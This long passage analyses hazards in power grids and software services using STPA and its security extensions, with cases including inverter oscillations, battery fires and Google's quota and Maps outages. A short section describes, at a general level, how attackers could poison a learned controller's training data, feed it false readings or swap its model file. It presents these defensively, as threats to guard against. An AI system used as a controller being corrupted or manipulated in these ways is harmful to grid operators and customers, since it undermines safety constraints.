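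The batteries could safely have discharged only 0.2. The aggregator had no way to know this, because the voltage readings go to the utility. The remedy is a new feedback path through which the utility sends the aggregator either the voltage or a discharge limit. An analyst who draws the control structure before anyone builds the system will see that this path is missing, which is a good reason to use STPA on distributed energy.

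### Demand response in smart homes

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Analysis in Complex Systems* (Karatzas and Chassiakos, 2020) applies STPA to a proposed design for demand response, in which households' consumption changes to suit the grid. In each home, an appliance controller sends a request to run a washing machine or heater. An admission controller accepts the request or passes it to a load balancer, which schedules it. A load forecaster predicts consumption, and a demand/response manager requests extra capacity from the local network operator.

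The study covers three losses (power shortages, lost customers and damaged grid equipment), three hazards and nine control actions. Karatzas and Chassiakos list 40 unsafe control actions, without claiming the list is complete, and turn ten of them into constraints. For example, the manager must keep requesting capacity during an overload, and the forecaster must update its prediction when the load schedule changes. The constraints mostly restate the unsafe control actions.

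The loss scenarios are more informative, especially those in which controllers pass each other incorrect information. In one, the load balancer overstates how many requests the system has rejected, so the manager demands unneeded capacity. In another, a running appliance is recorded at its lower standby power, so the balancer schedules more load than the network can supply.

The hazard list is the weak part of the analysis. The first of the three hazards is that the grid cannot meet unexpected demand, but several scenarios cite it for a different problem, operating outside capacity limits. Voltage does not appear in any of them, so an analyst working from this list could easily miss the aggregator's mistake on the feeder. Karatzas and Chassiakos also suggest that STPA can reveal hazards that traditional analysis cannot, but they did not try a traditional method on the same design.

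### Adding a learned forecaster

One scenario in the study involves a forecaster that is "not trained to meet requirements", though the study does not specify a learned model. A learned forecaster would need measured consumption, both to train on and to check its predictions against. The published design does not list this feedback for the forecaster. It gives the forecaster the load schedule and details of each appliance, such as the energy required, and sends measured consumption to the appliance controller.

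Adding that path creates a new loss scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the homes on a street would draw 100 kilowatts at six in the evening, and that the limit is 80. The forecaster correctly predicts 100, so the load balancer moves 25 kilowatts to later in the evening, and the meters record 75. The forecast now appears to be off by 25 kilowatts, although it was right and prevented an overload. If engineers retrain the model on these readings, it will learn to predict 75. The balancer will then not move any demand, and the street will draw 100 kilowatts, exceeding the limit.

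The study already includes the unsafe control action, in which the load balancer schedules more load than the capacity limit allows. But neither of the published scenarios about the forecaster's own errors explains this overload. One involves inadequate training and the other unreliable input data, whereas here the meters are accurate and the model fits their readings well. To prevent the overload, the balancer must report every load it moves, and the training team must add those loads back to the data before training or scoring the model.

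Forecast errors can also add up instead of cancelling if an aggregator uses one model for every home. Suppose the forecasts for 1,000 homes are each typically wrong by 0.5 kilowatts. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 16 kilowatts. If the model makes the same error for every home, perhaps because its training data did not include a public holiday, the total is wrong by 500 kilowatts. An analyst who draws all the homes as one box will miss this difference.

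Published STPA research offers little help with such cases. The most recent study of a virtual power plant appears to be *The Cyber Safe Position* (Gkoktsis and Peters, 2024). It analyses a solar plant connected to one and looks for ways to configure and run it that would withstand both malfunctions and attacks. There seems to be no comparable study of a virtual power plant or microgrid (a local network that can run on its own) from 2025 or 2026. STPA studies of learned dispatch or learned voltage control are also hard to find.

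### Grid batteries and probabilistic risk assessment

Batteries have had more attention. *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (Rosewater and Williams, 2015) examines a vendor's home-scale system, which stored between 3 and 30 kilowatt-hours and had no learned component. The main danger was thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can cool. The cell may then catch fire or release toxic and explosive gas.

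Rosewater and Williams defined three losses and six hazards, and drew a control structure that extended up to the utility and the manufacturer. They analysed one loop in detail, in which an energy management system sets how much power the inverter moves in or out of the battery, and a separate battery management system measures the cells and sends back the readings. They listed four control actions and 16 unsafe control actions, one for each combination of action and type.

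Two of the four "control actions" are feedback, because in them the battery supplies measurements and the battery management system passes them on. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, half of the 16 entries would then be possible causes to consider in the fourth step. Many entries, such as "Power command delay", are also too short to include a context.

Rosewater and Williams's best example is a software update that gives the energy management system a process model for the wrong type of battery. Every part then works as designed, but the commands may push the cells into thermal runaway. They suggest three remedies: the software could check the battery type before it starts, the technician could have to enter the battery's serial number, or the battery management system could enforce the limits itself. The last remedy would also protect against a learned controller that had changed in retraining,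 provided the update did not change the limits.

They compare STPA with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a system into parts, estimates how likely each failure is, and multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity. They object that new technology rarely has enough data for this. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, its designers estimated that a cell in one of its batteries would vent gas once in 10 million flight hours. They relied partly on the record of 14,000 similar cells in industrial use. By the time of a battery fire in 2013, there had been two such events in 52,000 flight hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate.

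The estimate was clearly wrong, but this does not show that STPA would have prevented the fire. Rosewater and Williams did not carry out a probabilistic assessment of the home battery, so their statement that STPA captured scenarios that such an assessment had not identified rests on a general argument about what these assessments leave out. A fault tree could include a wrong battery model if someone thought of it, though its probability would be a guess. They conclude more cautiously that STPA "may indeed be more cost effective", and someone still has to measure the costs.

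Unlike STPA, probabilistic assessment also ranks problems. Karatzas and Chassiakos acknowledge that they had no practical or reliable way to assess the importance of each unsafe control action. A utility with 40 of them and a limited budget would need another method to decide which to fix first.

### Conflicting commands

A later battery study supports STPA more strongly, because its most interesting scenario involves safety systems that work against each other. *Grid-scale Energy Storage Hazard Analysis & Design Objectives for System Safety* (Rosewater, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) analysed a hypothetical plant of about 2 megawatts and 8 megawatt-hours for the utility Arizona Public Service. The analysis included the people who buy such plants and the firefighters who respond to accidents in them.

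In one scenario, a few battery cells go into thermal runaway and the smoke detector triggers the fire suppression system. The system puts out the flames that had been burning off explosive gas, so the gas starts to build up. Ventilation could clear it, but on a hot day would also warm the remaining cells and feed oxygen to any open flame. Both systems can therefore add to the danger while working as intended. In another scenario, firefighters open the door to look because they cannot tell from outside that gas has built up. The study's design objectives include ventilation to prevent an explosion and a way for firefighters to get safety information about the plant.

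Conflicts are also likely among household devices. Culler and colleagues note that an aggregator can control electric vehicle charging through the car, the charger or the home's smart electrical panel. An aggregator might signal the car to stop charging during a peak while the panel, having detected spare solar power, signals the charger to start. Earlier, Karatzas and Chassiakos warned in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in Building Energy Risk Management* (2019) that the separate controllers for a building's demand, solar panels, battery and vehicles could issue conflicting commands, but each unsafe control action they identified involves a single controller.

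The method makes this easy to do because its third step considers one controller's commands at a time. An analyst can add the other controllers' commands to the context table, but the table soon becomes unmanageable. If nine other controllers might each be raising, lowering or holding their load, the number of contexts is multiplied by 3⁹ = 19,683. It is usually simpler to remove the conflict with a constraint, for example that each device obeys only one controller at a time and reports to the others which one.

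### Oscillations

Controllers on a grid can interfere with one another even when they agree about what to do. Suppose three inverters on the feeder measure the same voltage, and each tries to correct 40% of any error at every step. Together they correct g = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the error, so they overshoot slightly. If eₖ is the error at step k and the readings are up to date, then

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − g)eₖ

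The error dies away if g is between 0 and 2. An error of 0.020 becomes −0.004 and then 0.0008. But if the readings are one step old, the formula changes to

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − geₖ₋₁

With the delay, the error dies away only if g is between 0 and 1. A steady error of 0.020 becomes −0.004, then −0.028, and by the fifth step it is 0.038 and the swings are growing. Each inverter would still be stable on its own, because its g is only 0.4.

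The control structure looks the same whether the voltage settles or swings out of range. It shows that each inverter receives a reading, but not how old the reading is or how strongly the inverter responds. Karatzas and Chassiakos recommend STPA for smart grids partly because an analyst can extend it from a single home to the whole grid. STPA works well for finding out who needs which information, as with the aggregator that had no voltage readings, but less well when the danger depends on timing and response strength, which someone has to calculate or measure.

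*Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) uses STPA to decide which experiments to run. Its example is a low-voltage network with three control loops, none described as including a learned component. The substation adjusts its transformer taps and can tell buildings to export less power, while solar inverters adjust their reactive power. The study lists five losses and five hazards, and one of the hazards is voltage oscillation. For the inverters, it lists five hazardous control actions, one for each setting from maximum injection to maximum absorption. Three of these can cause oscillations if the inverter applies them too late.

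A command can be late because voltage readings reach the building's controller late, perhaps over a slow wireless network. The constraint that the system should not create voltage oscillations doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable, so Smith and colleagues turn the scenario into a laboratory test to find out. The engineer starts with the network running normally, delays the readings by, for example, 100 milliseconds or 1 second, and changes a building's load so that its inverter needs a new setting. The engineer then records the voltage at every load and repeats the test with delays at different buildings and at different numbers of buildings.

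These are sensible things to vary, since delay and the number of inverters together made the invented feeder unstable. But Smith and colleagues report no results, so their study shows how to get from a hazard analysis to an experiment, not that the experiment finds anything. Such tests are needed. Before the Iberian blackout of April 2025, power converters drove an oscillation at 0.63 hertz, according to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*. Each full swing at that frequency takes about 1.6 seconds, which leaves a control-room operator almost no time to respond.

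A learned inverter controller would need more of these tests. The inverters in Smith and colleagues' design follow a fixed rule relating voltage to reactive power, so an engineer can tell from the rule how strongly they will respond. A neural network's response could change with the weather, the time of day or any other input, so a delay that was harmless in one test might cause oscillations in another.

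## Can one analysis cover both accidents and attacks?

A voltage reading can reach an inverter late because a wireless network is slow or because somebody is deliberately delaying it. The inverter responds the same way in both cases. Several research groups have therefore extended STPA from accidents to attacks.

### STPA-Sec

Security teams often start from threats, asking who might attack, what steps they would take, and which barrier would stop them. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed starting instead from losses and the vulnerable system states that lead to them. In their method, STPA-Sec, analysts consider attackers only near the end. An organisation can change its own system, but it has little influence over attackers and may know little about them. There are also far fewer states to avoid than possible attacks.

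The first three steps are almost the same as in ordinary STPA. In the fourth, analysts look for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, illustrates this with a fire sprinkler. The hazard is a fire that the system does not suppress in time, and the unsafe control action is starting the sprinkler too long after smoke appears. A faulty detector could cause the delay, and so could an attacker who sends the controller false readings. Khan's remedy is a well-maintained fire extinguisher, which works without the controller.

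On the invented feeder, an attacker could record a reading of 0.97 and send it again when the true voltage is 1.04. The controller would then order too large an injection, as in UCA-1. The timestamps that C-3 requires would expose a stalled link but not an attacker who writes a new time on the old reading, so the utility also needs to verify who sent each reading and that nobody has altered it.

STPA-Sec gives analysts less help finding such attacks. Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security*, point out that STPA-Sec uses the same diagram of possible causes as STPA, without marking the ones that matter for security. Experienced analysts may manage without this, but others could miss a replayed reading. Later researchers added prompts for replayed, jammed and forged messages.

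Theft of information is also hard to fit into a control loop. Stolen meter readings could show a burglar which homes are empty, even if the theft changes no command to an inverter. An analyst can list loss of privacy among the losses, but a diagram of the readings that controllers need will not show every copy of the data. *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* reports limitations of this kind in systems built around data flows and proposes an extension of the method for such systems.

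### STPA-SafeSec and islanded generation

A control structure also omits most of the equipment that an attacker would have to get into. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, adds that equipment and gives safety and security equal weight. As Liew and colleagues describe it, the analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts carry out the first three steps of an STPA, but keep safety and security constraints in one set.
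2. They draw a second diagram, the component layer, which shows the physical devices and network connections in each control loop.
3. For each component, they consider threats to availability, such as blocking a message, and to integrity, such as altering it. These join the ordinary faults as possible causes.
4. They link each constraint to every component where something could violate it.
5. They give priority for detailed security analysis to the components with the most constraints, or the most critical ones, and look for the most cost-effective measures.

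Friedberg and colleagues applied the method to synchronous islanded generation, a technique that does not require a learned component. When a fault cuts a district off from the main grid, a local generator can keep supplying it as an electrical island. In the synchronous version, the generator also keeps its voltage in step with the main grid's so the two can be reconnected safely. Because no power line keeps them synchronized while they are separated, the generator's controller depends on measurements sent from the main grid over a communications network.

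Small errors matter because they build up. If the island's frequency differs from the grid's by Δf hertz, the angle δ between their voltages changes by 360 × Δf degrees per second. A difference of 0.1 hertz gives 36 degrees per second, so after five seconds the voltages are exactly opposed. The voltage across the open switch between them is

V = 2 sin(δ/2)

in per-unit terms, which at 180 degrees is twice the normal voltage. Closing the switch at that moment could wreck the generator.

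The controller also needs accurate clocks to compare the two angles. One cycle on a 50-hertz grid lasts 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of 1 millisecond looks like a shift of 18 degrees. On the control structure, all of this is a single arrow that carries the grid's phase angle to the controller. A component layer might divide it up like this:

| Component | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Effect on the controller |
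|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring instrument | Calibration fault | Altered settings | Receives a wrong angle |
| Clock | Lost time signal | False time signal | Misreads a correct measurement |
| Network link | Congestion or a broken cable | Blocked or delayed messages | Receives an old angle or none |

All three rows describe ways to violate the constraint that the switch must stay open unless the voltages are synchronized. If the same link also carries the switch's position, a second constraint depends on it, so the link ranks higher on the list.

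This mapping fills a gap, but the ranking it produces is rough because a component linked to many constraints may be very hard to attack, while an exposed device may be linked to only one. Liew and colleagues find it unclear how STPA-SafeSec defines its threats or estimates how likely attackers are to exploit them. They also note that it leaves out confidentiality.

### An industrial power plant

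In *Cybersafety*, Khan and Madnick report a more detailed analysis, carried out at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied a small industrial plant whose 21-megawatt gas turbine supplies about 60% of its site's electricity, and they mention no machine-learning component. In presentation slides, Khan advises analysts to assume that an attacker is already inside the system and ask what damage the attacker could do.

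They had trouble with the first step because the hazards they identified for the whole plant were either too general to be useful or tied to particular parts. So they listed the plant's critical functions and inverted those to get the hazards. They also extended the control structure to the gas, oil, water and electricity networks the plant depends on.

Their main example is the automatic voltage regulator, which controls the generator's voltage by adjusting the current in its field winding. They list 12 unsafe control actions for it. Several lead to overfluxing, in which the magnetic field in the generator's core becomes too strong and overheats it. The field's strength depends on voltage divided by frequency. If a generator turns at 80% of normal speed while the regulator holds normal voltage, the ratio is 1.00 / 0.80 = 1.25 per unit, so the core is overloaded by 25% even though the voltage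 looks correct. Under full field current with no load, a typical generator's core is damaged after about 12 seconds.

The loss scenarios involve every level of the plant. The regulator might receive a false voltage reading or the wrong position for the generator's circuit breaker. An attacker might exploit a contractor's legitimate access to the regulator. False displays or an altered operating procedure might lead the operator to make things worse.

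Khan and Madnick discovered that the plant had no overflux relay, a device that detects the condition and disconnects the generator. Such a relay costs about $6,000, against about $11 million for a generator set. They also recommended:

- a separate voltage reading for the operator that does not pass through the regulator's own feedback path
- interlocks that tie the generator's voltage to its frequency and the position of its breaker
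- changes to the procedure for connecting the generator to the grid, and to how the plant stores its procedures
- tighter rules for contractors' access to equipment

The missing relay is good evidence that one analysis can cover both accidents and attacks, because the relay would protect the generator from a broken regulator as well as a hijacked one. It is weaker evidence that the plant needed STPA, because a specialist in generator protection might have noticed the gap without drawing a control structure. Utilities have traditionally fitted these relays to generators above 100 megawatts, but Khan and Madnick cite existing engineering advice to fit them to smaller ones too. The altered procedures and the contractor's access are harder to find without a control structure.

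A related analysis looked at the turbine's fuel valve. If the generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid while the valve stays open, the turbine can spin until it breaks apart. MIT Energy Initiative's *Protecting our energy infrastructure* explains that an updated control system had replaced a mechanical bolt that guarded against this with software alone. The bolt was removed because testing it put extreme stress on the turbine and sometimes broke it. But an attacker who reached the software could disable the protection and open the valve. The team suggested bringing back the bolt, or at least considering a standalone electronic device.

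### Attack paths through learned components

A learned controller for the same valve would give attackers more ways to compromise the system. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or deployment software to cause wrong results or get past safety measures.

Someone who corrupts the training data can change a controller's behaviour without touching the controller. The change may show up only in rare conditions, so a release manager looking at an overall average would miss it. A faulty meter can also corrupt training data, but an attacker can target the hours when an error does the most harm.

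False measurements affect a controller already in service. Some attackers craft adversarial inputs, which contain small changes that exploit how a network has learned to classify or respond. Others simply send false readings that look ordinary. A novelty detector would probably accept a reading of 0.97 when the true voltage is 1.04, because 0.97 is also a normal value.

A compromised update replaces the model itself. In the development control structure, the release manager gives a safe command to install the version that passed its tests, but an attacker swaps the file before it reaches the installed controller. The controller has to check that the file it receives is the one the evaluation team approved. Better testing would not help, because the team tested a different model. The attacker may also be at the company that supplied the model, which is why CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators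 to find out how vendors use AI in their products and where they host the models.

The agencies published this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025, and the initial version still appears to be current. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control. They say large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network.

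Most of this suits a model that forecasts demand or predicts when a pump will need repair. It is harder to apply to the feeder controller, which has to send orders back to the inverters every minute. Nobody in a control room will review each order properly, so the utility has to rely on independent limits at the inverters.

### Attackers adapt

Unlike random faults, attackers study a plant's safeguards and look for the scenario its analysts missed. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that attackers using AI now find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. The group campaigns for more spending and rules on this kind of security, but the trend it describes makes any fixed list of scenarios less reliable.

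Attackers also undermine the usual calculations for redundancy, which assume that devices fail independently. If two protective devices each fail once in 1,000 demands, and fail independently, both fail together once in a million. But if both run the same software on the same network, an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the other, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Attackers can also target the safeguards themselves. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of an industrial plant in Saudi Arabia, apparently to cause an explosion, but they did not succeed.

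The best argument for using one analysis is that a constraint applies whatever the cause of a violation. Customer voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit whether the disturbance comes from a passing cloud, a software bug or an attack by a foreign government. *SAFE and Secure* takes this idea further than STPA-Sec does, with a method called SAFE that separates an error's effects on a component from its cause. Liew and colleagues explain that SAFE sorts erroneous inputs into seven categories, and that analysts work out what each would do to the component without asking whether it came from a fault or an attack.

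Liew and colleagues object that engineers need to know the cause to choose a good remedy. If nobody could realistically inject messages into a particular cable, making the cable reliable may be cheaper than having old equipment filter out false messages. The example of the replayed reading on the feeder supports their objection. The voltage limit and UCA-1 still applied when the cause changed from an accident to an attack, but C-3 did not. In general, the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions need revising when the system changes, while the scenarios and the detailed constraints that address them also need revising when attackers learn something new.

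Many attackers have not needed new techniques. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports on attacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, and had default passwords or none. An operator who had worked through an ordinary security checklist would have fixed these weaknesses without any hazard analysis, though Khan and Madnick may be right that such routine measures are largely ineffective against targeted attacks by advanced adversaries.

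### When safety and security conflict

Constraints placed in one set can still conflict. Khan and Madnick give the example of isolating a control system from outside networks, which makes remote attacks harder but stops its devices from updating their defences automatically. Staff then have to carry updates to each device by hand, and may bring malware with them. Fast automatic updates are also risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update showed in 2024.

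Retraining raises a similar problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend refining models regularly with new operational data, since a model can become less accurate as a plant changes. But each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the data or swap the model file. A utility could retrain only when monitoring shows that performance has dropped, but it would then keep an outdated model in service for longer.

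A fallback can also give an attacker a way to disable a controller. Under C-3, the feeder controller stops sending commands when its readings are too old. This is the right response to a broken link, but it lets anyone who can block the readings keep the controller off for as long as they like. The inverters' local rule therefore has to be good enough to run the feeder for days, and engineers who considered only accidents might have designed it to last an hour.

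Remote emergency stops are harder still. As with the stale reading on the feeder, no response is safe in every case. If a plant cannot verify who sent a shutdown order, obeying may hand control to an attacker, and refusing may prolong a real emergency. A stop button wired directly to the equipment avoids the problem where people are on site, but it doesn't help at an unstaffed substation.

Liew and colleagues found little research on how to identify conflicts between safety and security requirements. They use tables to track how the two sets of requirements affect each other, and demonstrate the tables on a commercial system that controls home batteries through the cloud. They also stress that conflicts cost more to resolve the later they are found, which is a practical reason for safety and security teams to work on the same control structure from the start.

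## Why did Google's reliability engineers adopt STPA?

In a large cloud service, most controllers are programs, and many of them control other programs. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep such services running, first used STPA in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025).

Before adopting STPA, Google's reliability engineers managed reliability largely with numerical targets. A service level objective sets a target for a service's performance, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The other 0.1% is the error budget, so a service with a billion requests a month may fail a million of them. In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast The Prodcast, Snover explains that developers can release changes as fast as they like until they have used up the budget, and then have to stop. The budget balances new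 features against stability.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, explains why error budgets were no longer enough. Ben Treynor Sloss invented site reliability engineering, so the criticism comes from inside the discipline. Error budgets worked well for web services that stored little data of their own. But Google's products can now cause losses that must never happen, such as a privacy breach or destroyed data, so the error budget for these losses is zero. A team can't wait until a zero budget runs low before slowing down, because even the first such loss is unacceptable.

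Falzone and Sloss also found their diagrams inadequate. Software engineers usually draw how data moves between programs. These diagrams don't show which arrows are commands and which are feedback, and one with more than 100 boxes gives no obvious place to start looking for flaws. Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes. One with only four boxes immediately showed that a controller lacked information it needed for its decisions. A small diagram is easier to search because it leaves things out, so its usefulness depends largely on the analyst's choice of what to omit.

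Their last complaint was about postmortems, the written reviews that follow an incident. Engineers look for patterns in these reviews and try to prevent whole classes of failure, but they can learn only from what has already gone wrong, and they have less to learn from as they get better at preventing failures. Making a system follow its design more consistently also doesn't reveal requirements missing from the design, such as the one missing at the English chemical reactor.

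### The quota rightsizer

Falzone and Sloss illustrate STPA with an outage they date to 2021. Google sets quotas on the computing capacity that some of its internal services can use. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service and cuts the quota of any that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer is the controller, the quota system is the controlled process, and the reported usage is the feedback. Falzone and Sloss do not describe the rightsizer as a learned component.

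The rightsizer's unsafe control action is to reduce a quota below what the service needs. In an invented example, a service uses 1,000 processors and the rightsizer sets every quota at 120% of reported usage. If usage is reported correctly, the quota is 1,200. If usage is misreported as 100, the rightsizer still does the arithmetic correctly but cuts the quota to 120, which is 12% of what the service needs.

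In the real incident, the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's actual use. Such figures came from several data collectors and went through some complicated aggregation. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the algorithm that adjusted quotas and much less to the numbers it received. Falzone and Sloss say they have found the same imbalance in one system after another.

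The quota system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the new quota was wrong, but it never notified anyone. This was a second feedback flaw, between the software and the engineers. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage, gives the delay as 30 days, and says there were signs of the coming change but nobody was monitoring them.

During those weeks the service still had its full quota and ran normally, but it was in a hazardous state because an outage would follow unless somebody cancelled the cut. In Perrow's terms, the delay loosened the coupling between a bad number and its effect, but the engineers could not use the delay because they did not know about it. An alert would have let the service's owners use that time to cancel the cut. An independent measurement of usage might have prevented the bad decision.

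A documented outage on 14 December 2020 looks very similar, and may be the same one despite the different year. According to Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, engineers had registered the service that handles user accounts with a new quota system in October, but parts of the old system remained and reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed the effect, and when it expired, automated systems cut the service's quota. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a single service reporting zero load, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID service error* (2020). Engineers fixed the problem quickly once they knew the cause. The timeline in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) shows that Google disabled quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and in all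 of them by 12:27. Most of the disruption ended four minutes later.

Falzone and Sloss write that the low usage figure "quickly jumped out" as a scenario when they analysed the rightsizer. They do not make clear whether they did the analysis before or after the outage. If it was after, they already knew what to look for, as Thomas did with the Mars Polar Lander.

### A design that had passed review

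Better evidence comes from a system that Google had not yet built. In a conference talk, *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) presented it as a case where STPA caught design flaws that traditional methods had missed. The system would take lists of road closures from an outside supplier and keep Google Maps up to date with them. It would compare each new list, or snapshot, with the previous one and send Maps only the differences. The developers had looked at the design and were ready to go ahead.

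Klein and colleagues name a single hazard, that Google Maps is out of step with the supplier's closures. The unsafe control action is that the comparing program does not order a closure when the closure is in the snapshot but missing from Maps. Their example shows how this could happen:

| Snapshot | Closures in the snapshot | Command sent | Closures on Google Maps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th Street | None needed | I-95, 14th Street |
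| 2 | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Add 25th Street (does not take effect) | I-95, 14th Street |
| 3 | 14th Street, 25th Street | Remove I-95 | 14th Street |

At the third snapshot, 25th Street is on both the old list and the new one, so the program finds no difference and never tries to add it again. The program's process model assumes that the previous snapshot matches Google Maps, but after one lost command, that assumption is false until the closure ends. If the street is closed for a parade, Maps will send drivers into the parade. The revised control structure adds the missing feedback, the list of closures actually on Google Maps.

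Klein explains on The Prodcast that the command in this scenario might be lost because a network request and all its retries failed. Klein and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that no component failed. The design flaw is that the system could not recover from an ordinary failure.

The first session took an hour and a half and revealed about three flaws, and the developers asked for more sessions. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours and found seven flaws, or roughly one for every four hours of work. The total included the fixes, which took little time because the engineers only had to rewrite a design document. Klein and colleagues estimate that finding the flaws later would have taken months.

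The design had already passed an ordinary review, so the case allows a rough comparison between that review and STPA. But the two did not get equal effort. Reviewers might also have found the problem with 25th Street if they had spent another 27 hours asking careful questions about lost messages, even without a control structure.

The engineers also examined only about 20% of the control structure. Klein says Google rarely completes an STPA, usually because the first fifth of the analysis reveals so many problems. His team ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent them, instead of by probability. Snover defends such changes as necessary in commercial software, and considers the MIT researchers absolutists who expect every problem to be solved.

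This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it fits poorly with the first reason for adopting the method. If some losses must never happen, a partial analysis cannot rule them out, because it removes only some of the ways they could occur.

### Misnamed cities

Google has also used CAST, STPA's companion method for investigating accidents. Barroso (2025), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, applied it to an incident in which Google Maps imported a United States Census dataset and showed wrong city names in six states. The dataset had passed its evaluation, and Google learned of the errors from users. An automated rollback then conflicted with corrections that staff were making by hand. Barroso does not mention a machine-learning component.

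The original root cause analysis attributed the error to inadequate evaluation tools and imperfect sampling of states. A reviewer who picked five states at random would have had about a 51% chance of missing all six bad ones, and a 24% chance with ten states. But a larger sample would have helped only if someone was checking the names, and Barroso found that the evaluation had no check for misnamed cities.

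The CAST analysis asked why each group's actions had seemed reasonable to it:

- **Program management** set the import policies and approved the dataset. It assumed that the data were equally good in every state, and did not know that the tool's default checks did not suit this type of data. It had never imported Census data with city names before.
- **The evaluation step** passed the dataset because nothing told it that the names were wrong.
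- **Engineering** thought a rollback might take a long time and expected program management to make quick fixes by hand. Responsibility for the repair had become diffuse as the teams changed.

Barroso also identified a wider cause: the system's surroundings had changed over time while its controls weakened. The root cause analysis had noted the conflicting fixes, but its improvement plan covered only evaluation and tools, while the CAST plan also covered incident response.

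Barroso concludes that CAST produced far more lessons and far better recommendations than root cause analysis. The additional findings are useful, particularly the one about engineers and managers each relying on the other. But the second investigation could build on the first, and an advocate of CAST judged the result. It would be fairer to give the same incident to two separate teams.

### Teaching software engineers

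Google's training began in 2021 with a class of 40. Holthaus reports that the first examples came from other industries. Engineers found accidents such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how they applied to software, so the instructors added examples from Google.

They next tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. The hardest thing to teach was how much detail to put in the diagram. A later three-day workshop covered the whole method and filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems.

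Google responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials, then began building a recorded course with homework and templates to guide engineers through an analysis of their own system. Google still plans to have an STPA expert join each analysis later. A company that wanted the same results would therefore need a few experienced analysts as well as a manual.

The exercise at the March 2026 STAMP workshop, set out in Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, used a decision that every software operator faces. A new version of a service may be causing errors, and a site reliability engineer has to decide whether to roll back to the old one. Here the controller is a person. Rolling back is unsafe if the old version has a security flaw or no longer works with the current database. This is the same problem as the invented feeder's old model, which no longer suited the wiring.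 Not rolling back is unsafe if the new version is harming customers, and participants used Thomas's four classes to explain why that might happen:

| Class | Why the service is not rolled back |
|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The engineer sees the errors but doubts that the rollback will work. |
| Feedback | Automated test requests succeed because they do not use the part of the service that is failing. |
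| Path of the command | A freeze on changes blocks the rollback. |
| Process behaviour | The service refuses the rollback because it would overwrite an emergency fix that someone made by hand. |

In the last case, a safeguard meant for one repair prevents another repair. The exercise shows that the method suits everyday operations, though its organisers wrote the answers in advance.

### Google's results

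Falzone and Sloss report that Google has analysed some of its most complex systems, spending engineer-weeks on each analysis, and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages. Engineers addressed them with both quick fixes and planned redesign. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) report in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has worked on dozens of internal systems over five years. The method also has a place in the discipline's main textbook, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which has a chapter on safety engineering for software. On its web page, Google says more cautiously that it is "exploring" STAMP.

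All of these accounts come from people who use or promote STPA at Google. They do not report how often the analysed systems had outages before and after the analysis, or how similar systems fared without it. The number of scenarios found is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have caused harm.

Thomas and colleagues claim that STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage. If so, the flaws were real, but somebody had the warning and did not act on it in time, as happened at JPL, where experts foresaw the false touchdown signal.

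Google also had a serious outage after it adopted STPA, and quotas were involved again. On 12 June 2025, an invalid automated quota update spread worldwide and disrupted Google Cloud for three hours, according to the company statement in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). The faulty code had been in place since 29 May, so the system was in a hazardous state for two weeks. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the code lacked proper error handling and a switch for turning the new feature on gradually. The outage shows that using STPA on some systems leaves others exposed. It does not show that the method fails, especially as Google may never have analysed this component.

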